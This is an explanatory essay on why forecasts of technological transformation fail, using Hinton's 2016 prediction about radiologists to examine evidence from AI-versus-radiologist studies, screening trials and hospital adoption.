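# Why forecasts of imminent technological transformation so often fail, and the case of Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists

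## What Hinton predicted in 2016, and the parts of a technology forecast

A technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will do, how many people will use it, or what it will change, by a certain date. People have long predicted that a new machine would soon transform an industry or eliminate an occupation, and many of the dates they named have passed without the change. In a well-known recent case, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in October 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on examples. Hinton helped develop it and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on such networks. Both the five-year and ten-year periods have now ended. *A decade after the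 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that demand for radiologists is growing fast. Hinton has called the forecast a bad one.

### The statement and its setting

Hinton made the remark in Toronto at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Its organizer, Creative Destruction Lab, a startup program at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, gives the date as October 27, 2016, in *Overview of the MKT4Intel*. About 600 executives, investors, researchers and officials attended, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). Hinton sat on a panel about the next few years of research with fellow machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

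*Is the Singularity Near*, a page on a teaching website about MRI, includes a transcript of Hinton's 2016 remarks. Hinton said that anyone working as a radiologist was like the cartoon coyote "that's already over the edge of the cliff" and has not yet looked down. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists" because "it's going to get a lot more experience". He then allowed that "it might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already", and added that the same message at a hospital "didn't go down too well". *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017), published in The New Yorker, contains a similar passage from an interview, in which the coyote is named as Wile E. Coyote. Later writers often combine the two passages.

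Nobody on stage objected. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls no pushback and remembers finding the argument compelling. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* points out that Sutton nods along in the video. Few people seem to have thought the remark important that day. The university's report leaves it out, and so do the notes that the panel's moderator, the investor Steve Jurvetson, posted that evening, *Deep Thinkers on Deep Learning* (steve.blog, 2016). But in Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), an attendee records it as a joke Hinton often made, that students should avoid radiology because the jobs would be gone in five years. The same attendee records Bengio joking, when Jurvetson pressed Salakhutdinov for a date on a different question, that serious scientists do not give timelines.

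The claim sounded reasonable because the most visible part of a radiologist's job, reading images, looked very much like a problem that deep learning had recently solved. Radiologists examine X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound images for signs of disease, weigh them against the patient's history and earlier scans, and write a report that another doctor acts on. Many also perform procedures guided by live images, supervise scanning and advise colleagues. In 2012 a convolutional neural network, a design that picks out small patterns such as edges and combines them into larger ones, won the main international contest in recognizing objects in photographs by a wide margin. Nobody had to write rules for what a dog looks like; the network adjusted itself until its answers matched the labels on a very large set of pictures. A scan is also a grid of pixels, hospitals hold millions of scans, and a network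 can train on more of them than any radiologist will see in a career, which is the point of Hinton's phrase about experience. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review written for radiologists, lists expert-level performance in screening for diabetic eye disease, classifying skin lesions and finding cancer in lymph nodes, all from studies published in the year or so after the Toronto panel.

### Capability, adoption, employment and advice

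Hinton's few sentences contain several claims, and different evidence bears on each. His claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years is a capability forecast, a claim about what a technology will be able to do by a date. The coyote comparison and his remark that there were already plenty of radiologists imply an employment forecast, a claim about how many people a job will still need by a date. "Stop training radiologists" is advice. Hinton skipped the adoption forecast, a claim about how widely people will use a technology by a date. His argument needs one, because before the software could replace radiologists, hospitals would have to buy it, regulators would have to let it report without a doctor, and someone would have to accept liability for its mistakes.

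Gans similarly distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his prescription. A computer scientist had the expertise to predict that software would take over the diagnostic task, but the prescription depended on many things outside that expertise.

Any of these parts of a forecast can be right while the others are wrong. Software might read scans better than people while hospitals hire more radiologists, either because cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans or because reading is only part of the job. Excellent software might go unused. Radiologists might lose work even without good software, if insurers cut what they pay for scans. The first case seems close to the situation in 2026. Some tools now interpret images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*, and the profession is short of people.

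The advice to stop training radiologists could be wrong even if the forecast was right, because training takes so long. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 counts four years of medical school after college, a year of general medicine, four years of residency and one or two more of subspecialty training. A student who left college in 2016 and went straight through would have finished in 2026 or 2027, about when Hinton's longer deadline ran out. That student's prospects depended on the demand for radiologists over the next thirty or so years, and what software could do in 2021 is weak evidence of that. Training too many radiologists is also a less serious mistake than training too few. Some of the extra radiologists would have to change fields, but if hospitals stopped training them and the forecast failed, the shortage would take about a decade to fill.

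A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it names. Hinton gave two horizons, which ended on October 27, 2021 and October 27, 2026. The second is hard to reconcile with "completely obvious", since an outcome that might take ten years is not obviously going to happen within five. He also left unclear what would count as success. *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?*, a 2017 explainer from the podcast Data Skeptic, asked whether the software was supposed to beat all radiologists in all medical facilities, which Hinton had not specified. A forecast that software would outdo the average radiologist at spotting one disease on one type of scan is far easier to fulfil than a forecast that it would write the whole report.

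A forecaster is well calibrated if the share of their forecasts that prove right matches their stated confidence, so about forty-five of fifty claims made at 90 percent should come true. Hinton's phrase "just completely obvious" is hard to read as less than 95 percent confidence. Even a well-calibrated person who makes twenty claims at 95 percent should expect to get one wrong, so a single miss cannot show that Hinton's confidence was generally too high. Showing that would take many forecasts from him or from people in the same position.

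A base rate is the share of similar past forecasts that came true. If, hypothetically, three of twenty earlier forecasts that a machine would soon replace a skilled occupation had proved correct, the base rate would be 15 percent. Someone hearing the radiology claim in 2016 could have started from that rate and raised or lowered it based on what was special about deep learning. It is hard, however, to decide which past forecasts are similar.

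### Others who agreed, and those who did not

Other experts made predictions similar to Hinton's. On September 29, 2016, four weeks before the conference, the New England Journal of Medicine published an essay by two physicians, the researcher Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, an architect of the 2010 US health reform. *Predicting the Future* (Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016) said that machine learning "will displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" in "years, not decades". They reasoned, much as Hinton did, that these doctors mostly interpret digital images, that an algorithm can take in the same images directly, and that its accuracy would soon exceed that of humans. Their forecast was about work and had no firm date. In 2017 Emanuel said that radiologists were "definitely out of a job in the next decade", according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Evolution,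 Not Extinction*. That forecast was about employment and, strictly, runs until 2027.

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla was blunter. "The role of the radiologist will be obsolete in five years," he said in an interview that CNBC reported in April 2017, according to Health Imaging's *Venture capitalist*. AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist* reports that two years later, at another Creative Destruction Lab event in Toronto, he said that "radiologists are toast" and that anyone still practicing in ten years would be killing patients. He had moved his deadline from 2022 to 2029 before the first one arrived.

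Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who founded Google's deep-learning project, told The Economist in June 2016 that a highly trained radiologist might be in greater danger from machines than the radiologist's own executive assistant. He gave no date, so the passage of time cannot refute his claim.

These four failures are not independent. Hinton and Emanuel both argued from the premise that radiology consists mainly of interpreting images, and all four men spoke within a year of one another in response to the same breakthrough. If that premise was wrong, it undermined every forecast that relied on it. An estimate of how often such forecasts fail has to draw on other technologies and decades.

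Radiologists disagreed at once. RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) reports that at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, a month after Hinton's panel, the radiologist Eliot Siegel said it was "silly to think we'll be replaced in 20 years or in our lifetimes" and predicted that there would be more radiologists, not fewer. *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*, an editorial by Siegel and Schilling published the next September, explained why success with photographs might not carry over to medical scans. The networks in the photograph contests learned to name common objects in small pictures, using huge labeled collections. An MRI examination is a series of related images, and the radiologist has to work out what, if anything, is wrong. Hospitals had plenty of scans but few with the abnormalities marked. One of the best public sets held about 1,000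 cases and marked only lung nodules. Siegel also made a forecast about adoption, saying that even if a robot that read as well as a radiologist had existed in 2017, the datasets and testing for US regulatory clearance might have taken as many as 20 years.

Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz answered Hinton by name in a talk on November 27, 2017, summarized in Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017). Langlotz compared reading scans to flying, where pilots hand the monotonous parts to the autopilot but passengers still want a pilot. *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019), a later editorial, added a more technical argument. A catalog of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging findings, while each study that had compared software with experts covered one disease or a handful. Radiologists also train to catch the rare ones. Langlotz's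 slogan was that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". Like Siegel, Langlotz was defending their own profession, but the editorial also discloses consulting fees, stock options and research contracts from companies that make imaging AI, so Langlotz had interests on both sides.

The most useful dissent came from economists close to the event itself. Ajay Agrawal, the lab's founder, told the same conference that machine learning would make prediction cheap, which would raise demand for jobs that need judgment and lower it for jobs whose main skill is prediction. Agrawal, Gans and their colleague Avi Goldfarb then took up Hinton's remark in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They identified five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term:

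- choosing which image to take
- using real-time images during procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- exercising judgment, which can mean overriding the machine on the strength of information it lacks

Gans has since quoted the passage with some satisfaction, but the three economists left open whether radiologists would thrive. They wrote that the profession's future depended on whether radiologists were the best people to fill those roles, and that other specialists, or a new job combining radiology and pathology, might fill them instead.

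### Hinton's revisions

Hinton has revised the forecast several times, and not always in the same direction. By 2018 Hinton was writing about deep learning for physicians, alongside David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto. The university's *A recipe to save lives* describes that work and Hinton's motive. One wife had died of cancer, a second was ill with it, and Hinton had seen different radiologists measure the same tumor inconsistently from month to month. Naylor added the forecast about adoption that Hinton's prediction lacked, warning of "an enormous amount of inertia in the system". In 2023, according to the resident in The New Republic, Hinton again predicted that software would match radiologists, this time within another 10 or 15 years.

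Hinton's best-known revision came in May 2025, when he told The New York Times that his 2016 statement had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong on timing but not on direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* also reports his new forecast that a radiologist and AI together would do most of the interpretation, and that radiologists would become "a whole lot more efficient".

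The 2016 wording supports part of this. The claim that networks would "do better than radiologists" because of "more experience" is most naturally about reading images, since that is what the networks would get experience of. But the coyote stands for people who work as radiologists, "plenty of radiologists already" is about headcount, and the attendee who wrote up the panel understood Hinton to be saying that the jobs would disappear. A claim about image analysis alone would not have implied anything about whether to train more doctors.

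A later interview probably explains the mismatch. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a transcript from June, Hinton says he based the 2016 remark on a former student who had become a radiologist, did not much like people, and only interpreted scans. So he may well have been thinking only of image analysis, and believed at the time that it was a radiologist's whole job. The 2025 account would then fairly report what he had in mind but poorly describe what he claimed.

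"Wrong on timing but not direction" also holds for only part of the statement. It is defensible on capability, but on employment the 2016 statement plainly predicted a decline. In the June interview, Hinton said that cheaper reading had led to more scans, and when asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today or more, he answered, "I don't know for sure". The physician Robert Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, suspects that over several decades medicine will ultimately need fewer radiologists, or the same number reading far more scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end", with radiologists consulted on a few very tricky ones, but he gives no date.

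## Tests and trials of AI against radiologists

Hinton's claim that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" is the part of his 2016 forecast that researchers can test most directly, by giving software and doctors the same scans and comparing how often each is right. Many groups have done so, but some of their studies prove more than others. The easiest kind compares a program with a few doctors on a single collection of images. It is harder to get good results at a hospital whose scans were not used to train the program, and harder still to show that doctors make better decisions when they can see its answers. The most convincing studies randomly assign real patients to an examination with or without the software. Evidence from such trials is strong mainly for breast screening.

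### How researchers score a reader

Suppose nine patients have chest X-rays, and four of them have pneumonia. A program scores each image from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stronger signs of the disease. The patients with pneumonia score 90, 80, 60 and 30, and the other five score 70, 50, 40, 20 and 10. If a doctor treats every score above 55 as positive, the program correctly identifies three of the four patients with pneumonia. Its sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies, is 75 percent. It also clears four of the five patients without pneumonia, so its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, is 80 percent.

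The doctor can trade specificity for sensitivity, or the reverse, by moving the cutoff. At a cutoff of 25 the program catches all four cases of pneumonia but clears only two of the five healthy patients, so sensitivity rises to 100 percent and specificity falls to 40 percent. The program itself is no better or worse, so a claim that software finds more disease means little without its false alarm rate.

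The area under the curve, or AUC, measures a program's performance across every possible cutoff. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. A simpler way to calculate the AUC is to pair each sick patient with each healthy one and find the share of pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score. In the example, the sick patient scores higher in sixteen of the twenty pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1.

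AUC is useful for ranking programs but much less useful for deciding whether to use one. *Nuances of interpreting X-ray analysis by deep learning* criticizes researchers for reporting little besides this number, because it gives doctors very little information about clinical value. This omission matters most when a disease is rare. In breast screening, radiologists find cancer in only five or six of every thousand women. At a specificity of 98.5 percent, about fifteen healthy women per thousand screened get a false alarm, and each percentage point of specificity lost adds about ten more.

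### CheXNet and the benchmark comparisons

The best-known claim that software had beaten radiologists came a year after the Toronto panel. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a convolutional network that detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The Stanford group included Andrew Ng and Curtis Langlotz, who was answering Hinton in public that same month. They trained the network on ChestX-ray14, a public set of more than 100,000 frontal chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases. Four academic radiologists labeled a separate test set, and the network scored higher than their average on F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of positive results that are correct).

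The four radiologists who competed with the network also supplied the reference answers, and nobody checked the images against laboratory tests or what later happened to the patients. The study therefore measured only agreement. The network's answers matched the radiologists' answers somewhat better than an average radiologist's answers matched those of the others. This is an achievement for a program, but it cannot show that the program was right where the radiologists were wrong.

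Ng announced the result on Twitter and suggested that radiologists should worry about their jobs. According to Practical Patient Care, many of them replied, and some pointed out that doctors diagnose pneumonia using the patient's symptoms and other information, not an X-ray alone. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner, who published an informal analysis of CheXNet the following January, did not blame the Stanford group for this confusion and thought they had chosen their terms carefully.

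Oakden-Rayner had more trouble with the data. The labels in ChestX-ray14 came from software that searched the written reports for names of diseases, and no doctor had checked them against the images. Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think* reports that when Oakden-Rayner checked, most of the cases labeled emphysema, a lung disease, showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin and may need different treatment. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found the same weakness in the other large public collections. Automatic labeling is especially prone to error when a report expresses doubt or rules a disease out, and radiologists who check the labels frequently disagree with them. Radiologists labeled CheXNet's test set by hand, which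 avoided the worst of these errors, but the network had still learned from the faulty labels.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out difficult cases. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that people who assemble medical datasets usually keep only scans with an unambiguous diagnosis, which doctors already read best, and discard blurry, dark or oddly angled ones. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image. A person who knows the patient has had an operation would not make that mistake.

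### Moving the software to another hospital

A program trained on one hospital's scans may learn patterns that hold only there. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained one version on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. They tested each version on new images from the same places and on images from a third source, a patient-care network at Indiana University.

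The version trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. The version trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on images from that hospital and 0.717 on the NIH images. Neither did significantly worse on images from Indiana than on those from its own training site, but the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate decline.

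The version trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, far better than either single-hospital version, but fell to 0.815 in Indiana. Zech and colleagues traced the high score to a shortcut, which was to use the hospital an image came from as a clue to the diagnosis. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The shortcut is useless within a single hospital, and there the combined version scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the single-hospital versions.

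They confirmed the explanation by building artificial training sets. When pneumonia was equally common in the images from both hospitals, the program did as well in Indiana as at home. When they made pneumonia ten times more common at one hospital, the program's score rose at home but not in Indiana. They caution that other differences between the hospitals may have contributed, but the experiment shows that a program can get an excellent benchmark score for a reason unrelated to the lungs.

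The size of the loss varies. Mousa writes that performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, but does not name the measure, and the figure is best taken as a bad case. The largest fall in the Zech study was about 12 points of AUC. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports a fall closer to Mousa's figure. Four standard networks did well on a public dataset of children's X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou. On images from a hospital in Hainan, where doctors had confirmed each case with laboratory and clinical evidence as well as the X-ray, the average F1 score of the worst affected network fell by 0.19, and its F1 score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32.

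Diagnostic software can perform worse on a new group of patients even within the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognize COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first group of patients and 0.67 on a second group there, whose X-rays were collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

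Developers can reduce these losses by training on more varied scans, and some recent programs have held up well. Yee, in *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, reports that Merlin, a Stanford program for abdominal CT, performed consistently on more than 44,000 scans from outside sites, according to its developers' paper in Nature. But Mousa reports that of the radiology programs US regulators cleared in 2024 whose makers said how many test sites they had used, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital.

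### Radiologists with the software's answer in front of them

Most software on the market is assistive, meaning it helps a doctor who signs the report, while autonomous software reports without a doctor. Assistive software should be judged by how accurate doctors are when they use it, because a more accurate program does not necessarily make them more accurate.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz with Pranav Rajpurkar, the lead author of the CheXNet paper, tested whether AI predictions improve radiologists' readings. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each disease. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the software's own probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The software alone was more accurate than about two-thirds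 of the participants, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their readings on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the software lacked, did improve them. Confident predictions from the software made the readings better, while uncertain ones made them worse.

The economists compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the software's answer too little weight relative to their own, and treated it as independent evidence when it was not. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and the radiologist's and the software's estimates of one patient's chance of having it are both 80 percent. If the estimates rested on separate evidence, each would multiply the odds by four, giving odds of sixteen to one, or 94 percent. But if both come from the same faint shadow on the same image, the second estimate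 adds almost nothing and the answer should stay near 80 percent, so a radiologist who treats them as independent becomes too confident.

They concluded that, unless training or better design can correct these errors, hospitals would usually do better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the software than to have one advise the other.

In other studies, doctors made the opposite error and trusted a program too much. In a 2004 experiment, two groups of breast specialists read the same mammograms, one with software that marked suspicious spots and one without. Mousa reports that the group with the software identified barely half of the cancers and the other group 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark, perhaps because many readers took an unmarked film to be clean. Newer programs that explain their advice can cause a similar problem. In a study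 of chest imaging published in *Radiology* in August 2026, good explanations from a language model made readers more likely to accept correct advice but could also lead them to accept incorrect advice, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Experienced readers seemed less easily misled.

These findings are compatible, because a doctor can undervalue a program's advice in general and still follow it when it is wrong but persuasive. But all these experiments used stored images, and doctors may read differently when no patient depends on the answer. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammography readers that found essentially no relationship between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy on real patients. If test sets are such a poor guide to how doctors perform in practice, software also needs trials with real patients.

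### The Swedish screening trial

When Hinton's five-year deadline arrived, even the evidence on breast screening, where research had gone furthest, came largely from tests on old mammograms. A typical example is *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The researchers ran the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with such cancers through a program that scores risk from 1 to 10, and checked whether it had pointed to the right spot. This kind of study can show that a program might have caught a cancer, but not what radiologists would have done with the warning. Since every woman in this study had cancer, it also couldn't measure false alarms. One of the four researchers worked for ScreenPoint Medical,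 which makes the screening program Transpara.

Three months later Lång and colleagues in Sweden began enrolling women in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomized trial of AI in a breast screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022 they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women with AI support and 52,872 without, after 19 exclusions. The median age was just under 54. In the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the AI group the software first scored each examination for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious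 areas.

An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per thousand with AI support and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052), and the researchers claimed only that AI support had not made detection worse. Doctors called back 2.2 percent of the women in the AI group for more tests and 2.0 percent of the others, and 1.5 percent of each group had a false alarm.

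The gap widened in the results for the whole trial population. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, an increase of 29 percent, and the AI group required 44 percent fewer readings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that false alarms did not rise significantly and that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

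The trial's main outcome, though, was the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed or that grew quickly after it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI support was non-inferior, meaning that it did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. It succeeded, because the upper end of the interval was just inside that margin. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

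Sensitivity was 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the comparison group, a significant difference, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both. Sensitivity was higher with AI across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger (38 against 48), but the paper reports these counts only descriptively.

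Sensitivity in a screening trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Per thousand women screened, this was 6.4 out of 7.95 in the AI group and 5.0 out of 6.76 in the other. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the 1.4 more cancers found at screening, and very little from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 extra cancers would have been found at the next round, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused the woman any trouble, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment with no benefit. The expert panel believes that the size and type of the extra cancers point to a real benefit. That seems reasonable, but it is an inference from the tumors' appearance, and the numbers from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

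MASAI is the best evidence that AI improves a radiologist's work, but it did not test software alone against radiologists. It compared two radiologists with one or two radiologists using software, so a person still read every mammogram. The trial also can't show whether the benefit came from sorting the examinations so that the risky ones got more attention, which would fit the conclusion of the Agarwal experiment, or from the help with detection. The reduction in workload depends on Sweden's use of two readers per mammogram, since a screening program with one reader has no second reading to save.

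Studies without random assignment point the same way. The expert panel lists increases in detection of 17 and 18 percent, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of such software across Germany's national program. The study that comes closest to replacing the radiologist with software is from Norway. Moshina and colleagues, whose work Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial program on 30,724 past examinations that used tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays. The program's AUC was 0.93, counting both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers. If it had read every examination first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by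 about 70 percent and 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening would have been missed. That is a very good result for software working alone on most cases, but it was calculated from past examinations, and nobody has yet tested the arrangement in a randomized trial like MASAI.

### Programs that read many kinds of scan

Langlotz's objection that each program covered only one or a few diseases was fair for most of the decade, but it is less fair now because developers have found ways to train one program on many findings at once.

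On September 18, 2026, the journal Science published a paper on RADAR, a program that reads abdominal CT scans taken with contrast dye. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University and other institutions built it. Most earlier programs stayed narrow because doctors had to mark each disease on each training scan by hand, which is slow and expensive. RADAR learned from more than 400,000 scans and the reports radiologists had already written about them. Its developers divided each scan into organs and matched each organ with the sentences about it in the report, so the program learned to connect a remark about the liver with the liver rather than the whole abdomen. According to their summary, RADAR covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures.

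The program reached an AUC of 0.913 on nearly 40,000 real examinations, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), a Chinese news report that discusses the paper in relation to Hinton's forecast. In a test against 26 radiologists from several hospitals, its average accuracy was higher than that of 23. With the program's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10 percent, their reading time fell by more than 30 percent, and junior doctors performed like senior ones.

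This is the closest anyone has come to what Hinton described, and it contrasts with the disappointing average in the Agarwal experiment. But the developers' summary gives the radiologists' gain in sensitivity without a matching figure for specificity, and readers can raise their sensitivity just by calling more scans abnormal. The reading test also took place outside ordinary hospital work. The 146 findings cover one part of the body on one type of scan and amount to under 1 percent of the nearly 20,000 terms in Langlotz's catalog, although common findings make up much of a radiologist's day.

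A narrower study four weeks later gave a more mixed result. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports on SCARLET-1, in which Anindo Saha and colleagues trained a program on 18,471 prostate MRI scans and tested it on three groups of men from outside that set. Its AUC for detecting cancers of at least moderate grade was between 0.84 and 0.89, which the researchers judged comparable to radiologists' readings in normal care. With a fixed cutoff that favored specificity, the program found about 26 percent more high-grade cancers than radiologists in a Swedish screening group but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In another screening group, it cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19 percent and found about as many serious cancers. A cutoff that works well in one population may not work in another, so Saha and colleagues want each hospital to test the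 program on its own patients and keep monitoring it.

General chatbots were not designed for radiology, but patients and trainees already show them scans. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases, about half of them CT scans and the rest X-rays and MRI scans. Two experienced radiologists chose cases that had one definite diagnosis, which could be made from the image alone. Each reader had to give a single diagnosis, which earned a full point if exact and half a point if partly right. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83 percent and four trainees 45 percent. The best chatbot, GPT-5, scored 30 percent and the worst, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1 percent. More reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-5's score.

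That result lasted about three months. In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, from the same group at CRASH Lab, reported that Google's new model had scored 51 percent. A second version of the test followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a new scoring system in which readers rate their confidence. They gain more points for a confident correct answer, lose as many for a confident wrong one, and score zero for "I don't know". Radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone.

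So within a year the gap in accuracy had nearly closed, and what remained came mostly from models guessing when they should have declined to answer. Several would have scored much better if they had guessed less. The test is deliberately hard, as the radiologists' own score shows, so it is a poor guide to performance on the routine scans that fill most of a working day. It also probably understates radiologists' accuracy, because it leaves out the earlier scans and patient history they would normally look at. But every case contains something to find, while in practice much of the skill lies in checking scans that are probably normal.

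Companies' own tests are more favorable. The 2026 *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, from the Australian firm Harrison.ai, reports that the firm's program was the only one tested that met the passing standard on a simulated part of the examination British radiologists take to qualify. The result is useful, but it is weak evidence for how the program compares with doctors, because the company chose and marked its own test.

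### Which tasks, and by when

The table lists the best evidence for each task. Hinton's forecast is judged here only on how well AI reads scans, not on whether hospitals used the software.

| Task | Best evidence | Setting and date | Did AI do better than radiologists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray | Rajpurkar and colleagues; Zech and colleagues at other hospitals | Stored images, 2017 and 2018 | By 2021 on one benchmark, but not dependably elsewhere |
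| Finding breast cancer at screening, software with a radiologist | Gommers and colleagues | Randomized trial in Sweden; women enrolled 2021–22, final results 2026 | By 2026, as a partner to radiologists |
| Finding breast cancer at screening, software alone for most women | Yao and Chae | Past examinations in Norway, 2026 | Not yet shown |
| Detecting serious prostate cancer on MRI | Hall | Three outside groups of men, October 2026 | About level by 2026 |
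| Detecting 146 findings on abdominal CT | Sina; *RADAR* | Past scans and a test with 26 radiologists, September 2026 | By 2026, in tests |
| Diagnosing hard cases of many kinds with a general chatbot | The Decoder | 200 selected cases, 2026 | Not yet, though close on accuracy |

Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong for nearly every task. By October 2021 a program had outscored the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia, which could be cited in the forecast's defense. But the test measured agreement among doctors on images from one source, and by 2018 Zech and colleagues had shown how much such a score could fall on another hospital's images.

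Hinton's ten-year forecast came closer to being right than the state of the profession would suggest. The Science paper came out thirty-nine days before the deadline and the account of the prostate study thirteen days before, and both describe software that matches or beats specialists on a task radiologists do every day. Hinton was just about right by October 2026 if "do better than radiologists" means doing better than most of them on a large set of common findings in one type of scan, under test conditions. None of these studies tested whether software can do the whole reading, for whatever scan arrives and taking into account the patient's history and earlier images, so in that sense his claim remains a forecast.

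## How hospitals have used AI for reading scans

Accurate software affects radiologists only if hospitals use it, and Hinton's forecast did not account for this. By 2016, American clinics had been using software to help read mammograms for well over a decade, with little benefit to patients.

### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2018

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker, the first program for computer-aided detection. The software marked spots on a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether any needed a closer look. According to Mousa, radiologists who used the software in early trials were more accurate than those who didn't.

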